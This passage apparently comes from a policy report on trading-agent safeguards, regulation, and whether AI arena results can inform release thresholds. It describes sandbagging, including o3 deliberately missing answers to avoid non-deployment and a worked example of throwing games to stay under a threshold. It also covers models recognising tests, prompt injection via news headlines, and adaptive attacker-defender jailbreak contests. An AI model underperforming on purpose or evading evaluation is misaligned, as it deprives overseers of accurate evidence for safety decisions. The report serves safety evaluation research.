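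The separate accounts are the strongest protection. Even if every model had lost everything on Kalshi, the total loss there would have been $60,000. It is also harder for cheating to spread because the agents have no channel for communicating with each other.

The 15% limit is weaker because it treats related markets as separate. An agent could put 15% into each of five contracts that all depended on the same storm. Grok 4.20's sudden loss in February came from several related bets.

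Human monitoring has limits too. Each agent made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, so the six agents together completed 192 to 576 rounds of decisions a day. A person could notice unusual behaviour but could not realistically study every decision before it took effect. The rules also prohibited people from overriding individual trades.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the accounts were too small to affect prices. That is probably right for popular contracts but less certain for thinly traded ones. A $1,500 bet buys 7,500 contracts at 20 cents, and far fewer may be on sale at that price. If all six agents made the same bet, they could spend $9,000. The safeguards suited a small experiment, but they would not prevent a crash if thousands of people ran similar agents.

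### Who is responsible?

Existing rules for automated trading already require some of the protections that worked in simulations. Wang and Saxena explain that the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A European Union rule, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders. The SEC used Rule 15c3-5 against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty.

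FINRA (2026), which oversees US brokers, reminded its members that its rules and the securities laws still apply when they use AI. A broker that let an agent send unlimited orders could therefore face regulatory action whether the agent was a language model or an ordinary program.

Research prototypes often lack such limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released their code, and none of those enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. The released programs could not send orders to a broker, so the missing limits would matter only once somebody connected one to a real account. But two of the programs were already unsafe to run because they ran code written by the language model directly on the user's computer, where hidden instructions in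 a news headline could lead to harmful code running.

Responsibility is less clear when a customer connects an outside company's agent to a brokerage account. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about this, including whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties and when an agent's developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They pointed out that brokers' disclaimers deny any control over the agents, while AI developers have mostly operated outside securities regulation. If an agent misreads an instruction and sells a customer's investments at a loss, the customer may have no one to seek compensation from.

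Fraud raises a different problem, because US securities law often requires proof of scienter, meaning that someone intended to deceive or was extremely reckless. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall uses OpenAI's July incident to ask what could replace scienter if an AI agent commits a financial crime without human instruction. Scienter would be easy to prove against an owner who told an agent to spread a rumour, but hard to prove against one who only asked for the highest possible return and did not know about the rumour. The law could instead require owners to supervise their agents reasonably, so that a regulator would have to prove only that the owner ignored an obvious risk.

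Even clear liability would not prevent the harm agents can cause by acting alike. In the simulated crash, each agent sold 300 shares that its owner held, and an order of that size would pass most brokers' checks. No single owner or broker caused the fall. The Bank of England's committee said in March that firms deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the harm to everyone else if markets become more prone to sharp moves.

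Rules for individual firms may therefore be insufficient. Breeden argued in June that the Bank's existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. The market-wide switch that Breeden suggested would address the gap more directly, but its designers would have to choose what triggers it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a freeze sensitive enough to stop the crashes also halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong.

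## Could arena results guide safety decisions?

A company deciding whether to release a model has to set in advance what test result would stop the release, get the result in time, and have good reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could. With some care, a company can meet the first two conditions using an arena. But an arena can't guarantee that a model performs as well as it can, so a high score is much better evidence that the model is dangerous than a low score is that it's safe.

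### What the companies' safety frameworks measure

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. None of the thresholds depends on a contest. The closest the policy comes to one is its goal that Anthropic's internal testers should be better at finding ways around the company's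 safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, is also absolute. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level.

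Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds, which warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. These thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so the wording would allow the use of contest results.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. People already disagree about whether the research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, has been met. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic's stock-market filing stated that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has.

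Cotra works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, but did not take part in the METR investigation she relies on. The investigation found that Anthropic's models, measured on an internal version of the Epoch index, had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI. Public arena results are easier to check because anyone can study the game records and recalculate the ratings.

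### Why look for another measure?

Fixed tests of dangerous capabilities are saturating too. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

Longer tasks help only temporarily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, they would reach 108 hours in a little over seven months. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, so each new task at that level would require more than 100 hours of skilled work.

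An arena avoids this expense because the opponents supply the difficulty, but it needs some way to pick a winner. Picking one is hard in the kinds of work that models still do badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If models competed at this task in an arena, the same staff would have to judge every match.

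OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average log score on new text with the sign reversed. Measuring loss requires no opponents. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

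Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into different units, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limits on pre-training loss as part of a wider scheme but warn that developers could game them. A developer could leave a model bad at predicting some unimportant feature of text, which would raise its loss without making it much less capable. An arena has neither problem, because it tests the finished model and can pit different companies' models directly against each other.

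### Tying a threshold to a fixed opponent

An ordinary arena rating is a poor threshold for safety decisions because it depends on the other players. If a company promised to add safeguards once its model reached 1,500 in Game Arena, it might have to act only because somebody entered a very weak model, which moved the zero point and raised every other model's rating.

The company could instead promise to act once its model scored 75% against one unchanging opponent, equivalent to a lead of about 191 Elo points. Over 400 games, the standard error of that score would be about 2 percentage points.

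A frozen copy of an older language model can play almost any game, but somebody has to keep it running, and companies regularly retire models. Game engines are more durable because anyone can save a version of one, such as the chess engine Stockfish, and run it at the same settings years later. However, strong engines exist only for some games.

A forecasting threshold needs a panel of human experts for comparison, and their performance is hard to hold constant. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, so its standard is fixed but increasingly out of date. Metaculus's Pros make new forecasts each season, but their AI tools also improve, so a threshold based on matching their accuracy keeps changing.

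A fixed opponent brings back some weaknesses of a fixed test. Developers can train their models against it, and once a model wins every game, the results can't show how much stronger it is than the opponent. Organisers could reduce both problems by using several opponents of different strengths and keeping some of them secret.

Deciding what score should count as dangerous is harder. Nobody knows what poker rating would make a model a threat, and the evidence connecting game ratings to other abilities is weak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct method, in which one group of novices simulates the main steps of a biological attack with access to a model and another group does so without it. The group without the model serves as the fixed opponent, and the difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps, which is what the safety frameworks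 are concerned with.

Arena ratings may be more useful for predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data. One method used a model's release date to predict its Chatbot Arena rating, then used the rating to predict the model's score on another test. Apollo Research applied this method to tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Because the rating is only an intermediate step, nobody has to decide which rating is dangerous. But the forecast will fail if the relationship between ratings and test scores changes, for example because companies start training harder for visitors' votes.

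### How long results take

| Test | Time until there is a result |
|---|---|
| Game league | Hours or days |
| ForecastBench, preliminary table | About 10 days |
| ForecastBench, main table | 50 days |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | About eight months from the start of the season |
| Trading, for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 | About a year to reach t = 2 |

If OpenAI had entered Astra in ForecastBench on August 7, when it announced its concerns, Astra would have reached the main table on September 26. ARC Prize's score for GPT-6 is dated September 2. The preliminary table would have been quick enough, but the Forecasting Research Institute bases it only on questions about data series, which suit language models particularly well.

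FutureEval is slower still. Its spring season ended on April 15, and Metaculus published the comparison with the Pros in September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 by then, but the newest OpenAI model among the top twelve in Metaculus's comparison of its own bots was GPT-5.2.

A developer can get a forecasting result sooner by asking about events that happened after the model's training data end. If the data end in March and the developer tests the model in August, it already knows the answers to five months of questions. Later information can leak into a backtest like this, but the developer is better placed than outsiders to prevent it, because it knows what was in the training data and can give the model saved news articles instead of a search engine.

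Slow results can still inform decisions after a release. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and three forecasting seasons a year would fit that schedule. If a tournament revealed an unexpected ability, a company could restrict access to its model unless it had published the weights, since other people would then have copies.

### Did the system do its best?

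A model can score below its ability because the testers used it badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven company policies that address capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities. Google's framework, for example, calls for appropriate scaffolds and computing power in tests. It also warns that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does.

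Open tournaments are good at attracting developers who can build good scaffolds. Metaculus offered outside developers a $50,000 prize pool in spring 2026. Because a good scaffold can add so much, a company that tested its model with only a simple setup could badly underestimate what its customers will be able to do with it.

A prize motivates the developers, but their model may still deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3, while answering chemistry questions, came across documents suggesting that the company would not deploy a model that scored too well. It reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.

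A model could hide its ability in an arena by deliberately losing some of its games. If it could score 90% against a fixed opponent and the threshold is 75%, it could stay below the threshold by throwing a little over one in six of the games it would have won. Real players also blunder, so a few deliberate blunders would be hard to identify. Having an opponent may still make deliberate underperformance less likely. Reinforcement learning often rewards winning, so a model may compete hard by default, and losing a long game convincingly is harder than choosing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test.

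*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well.

Extra training worked better, and the sandbagging models showed their full ability after training on a single correct demonstration of the task. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. But the training does give a better estimate of what the model can do, which is what matters for a safety decision. An organiser could apply the same check in an arena by briefly training a copy of the model on the game and measuring how far its rating rises.

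A model is more likely to deliberately underperform if it knows it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests by asking them whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench as a test.

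Game leagues are especially easy to recognise as tests, since few people would ask a chatbot to play 20,000 hands of poker except to test it. A question about next month's inflation looks much more like ordinary work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged this problem. In its policy, Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the risks it was still developing ways to assess.

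Low scores can be uninformative even when nobody suspects sandbagging. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three days to trade with imaginary money. It made no trades on Kalshi and 76 on Polymarket, where it gained 6%. The instructions encouraged models to trade only when they expected a profit, so staying out of Kalshi may have been sensible. Either way, its 0% return there doesn't show how well it could have traded.

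A model is very unlikely to beat a strong chess engine by accident, so a win is good evidence that it plays chess well. A loss could mean that the model was weak, badly set up or not trying to win. An arena result could therefore justify extra tests or safeguards, but it shouldn't excuse a company from them. This matters because Anthropic expects early arguments that a powerful system is safe to rest largely on what the system can't do.

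### When the opponent is an attacker

Arenas are more directly relevant to safety when the contest itself involves a risk, as when one AI agent tries to make another break its rules. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three models take turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per contest and could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones.

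The attackers succeeded in at most 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 8% to 17% over 15 attempts, depending on the defender. They benefited from seeing their earlier attempts, not just from having more tries. In a separate experiment, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't won none.

The averages also hid weaknesses in particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall record as a defender, but it failed in 30 of 60 contests when its task was to protect a secret. GPT-5.4 failed in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In a different task, Gemini accepted false claims of authority 26 times out of 60, while Opus never did. A company that set a limit on the average failure rate could approve a model that fails half the time at a task its customers depend on.

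Jain and colleagues found that recorded successful attacks work badly as a fixed test for new models, although such a test would take fewer resources. The recorded attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% against the others. A new model could therefore pass the test easily and still be vulnerable to an attacker that adapted to it. Freezing the attacking model instead of its attacks avoids this problem, because the attacking model can still adapt to each defender.

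A threshold for such a contest would have to specify the rules in detail, including how many attempts attackers get and whether defenders can remember earlier ones. Attackers' success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successful attacks. Attackers using the same instructions won 57% of contests when defenders could not remember earlier attempts and 31% when they could.

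A good record as a defender does not prove safety either. AI attackers sometimes refuse attacks that a human criminal would carry out. Three attackers together also found about twice as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many contests.

### Simulated and live markets

Tests of trading agents can use live trading, paper trading or a simulated market.

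| | Live trading | Paper trading | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's effect on prices | Real | None | Whatever the researchers assume |
| Other traders | Respond to the agent | Set the prices but can't respond to the agent | Programs or other AI agents |
| Repeating the same conditions | Impossible | Possible only with recorded prices | Easy |
| Direct harm to other people | Possible | None from the trades | None from the trades |

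Paper trading can make a losing strategy look profitable because it fills orders that a real exchange would reject, as in Prediction Arena. The rejected orders would probably have been more profitable than average, since sellers are most willing to accept a price that is too high. Suppose half of an agent's orders would gain 5 cents each and the other half would lose 4. In paper trading, the agent gains an average of half a cent per order. If real sellers accept all the bad orders but only half of the good ones, the agent loses an average of 1 cent per completed order.

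Prediction Arena can't show how large this effect is in practice, because it used different models for real-money and paper trading. A better experiment would have the same model trade both ways over the same days.

A simulated market can include the agent's effect on prices, but the reliability of the result depends on the researchers' assumptions. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, for example, the number of agents needed to cause a crash depended on how many other traders were ready to buy. A model's behavior in a simulated market is also weaker evidence of what it would do with a customer's savings than its behavior in a real market would be.

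For some safety questions, a simulation is the only acceptable choice. For example, researchers can't start a crash on a real exchange to see whether a new model makes it worse. In a simulation, they can run the same crash hundreds of times with the old model and the new one, and the comparison may hold even if the simulated market isn't fully realistic. They could then use small live accounts to check assumptions such as how often real sellers reject an order.
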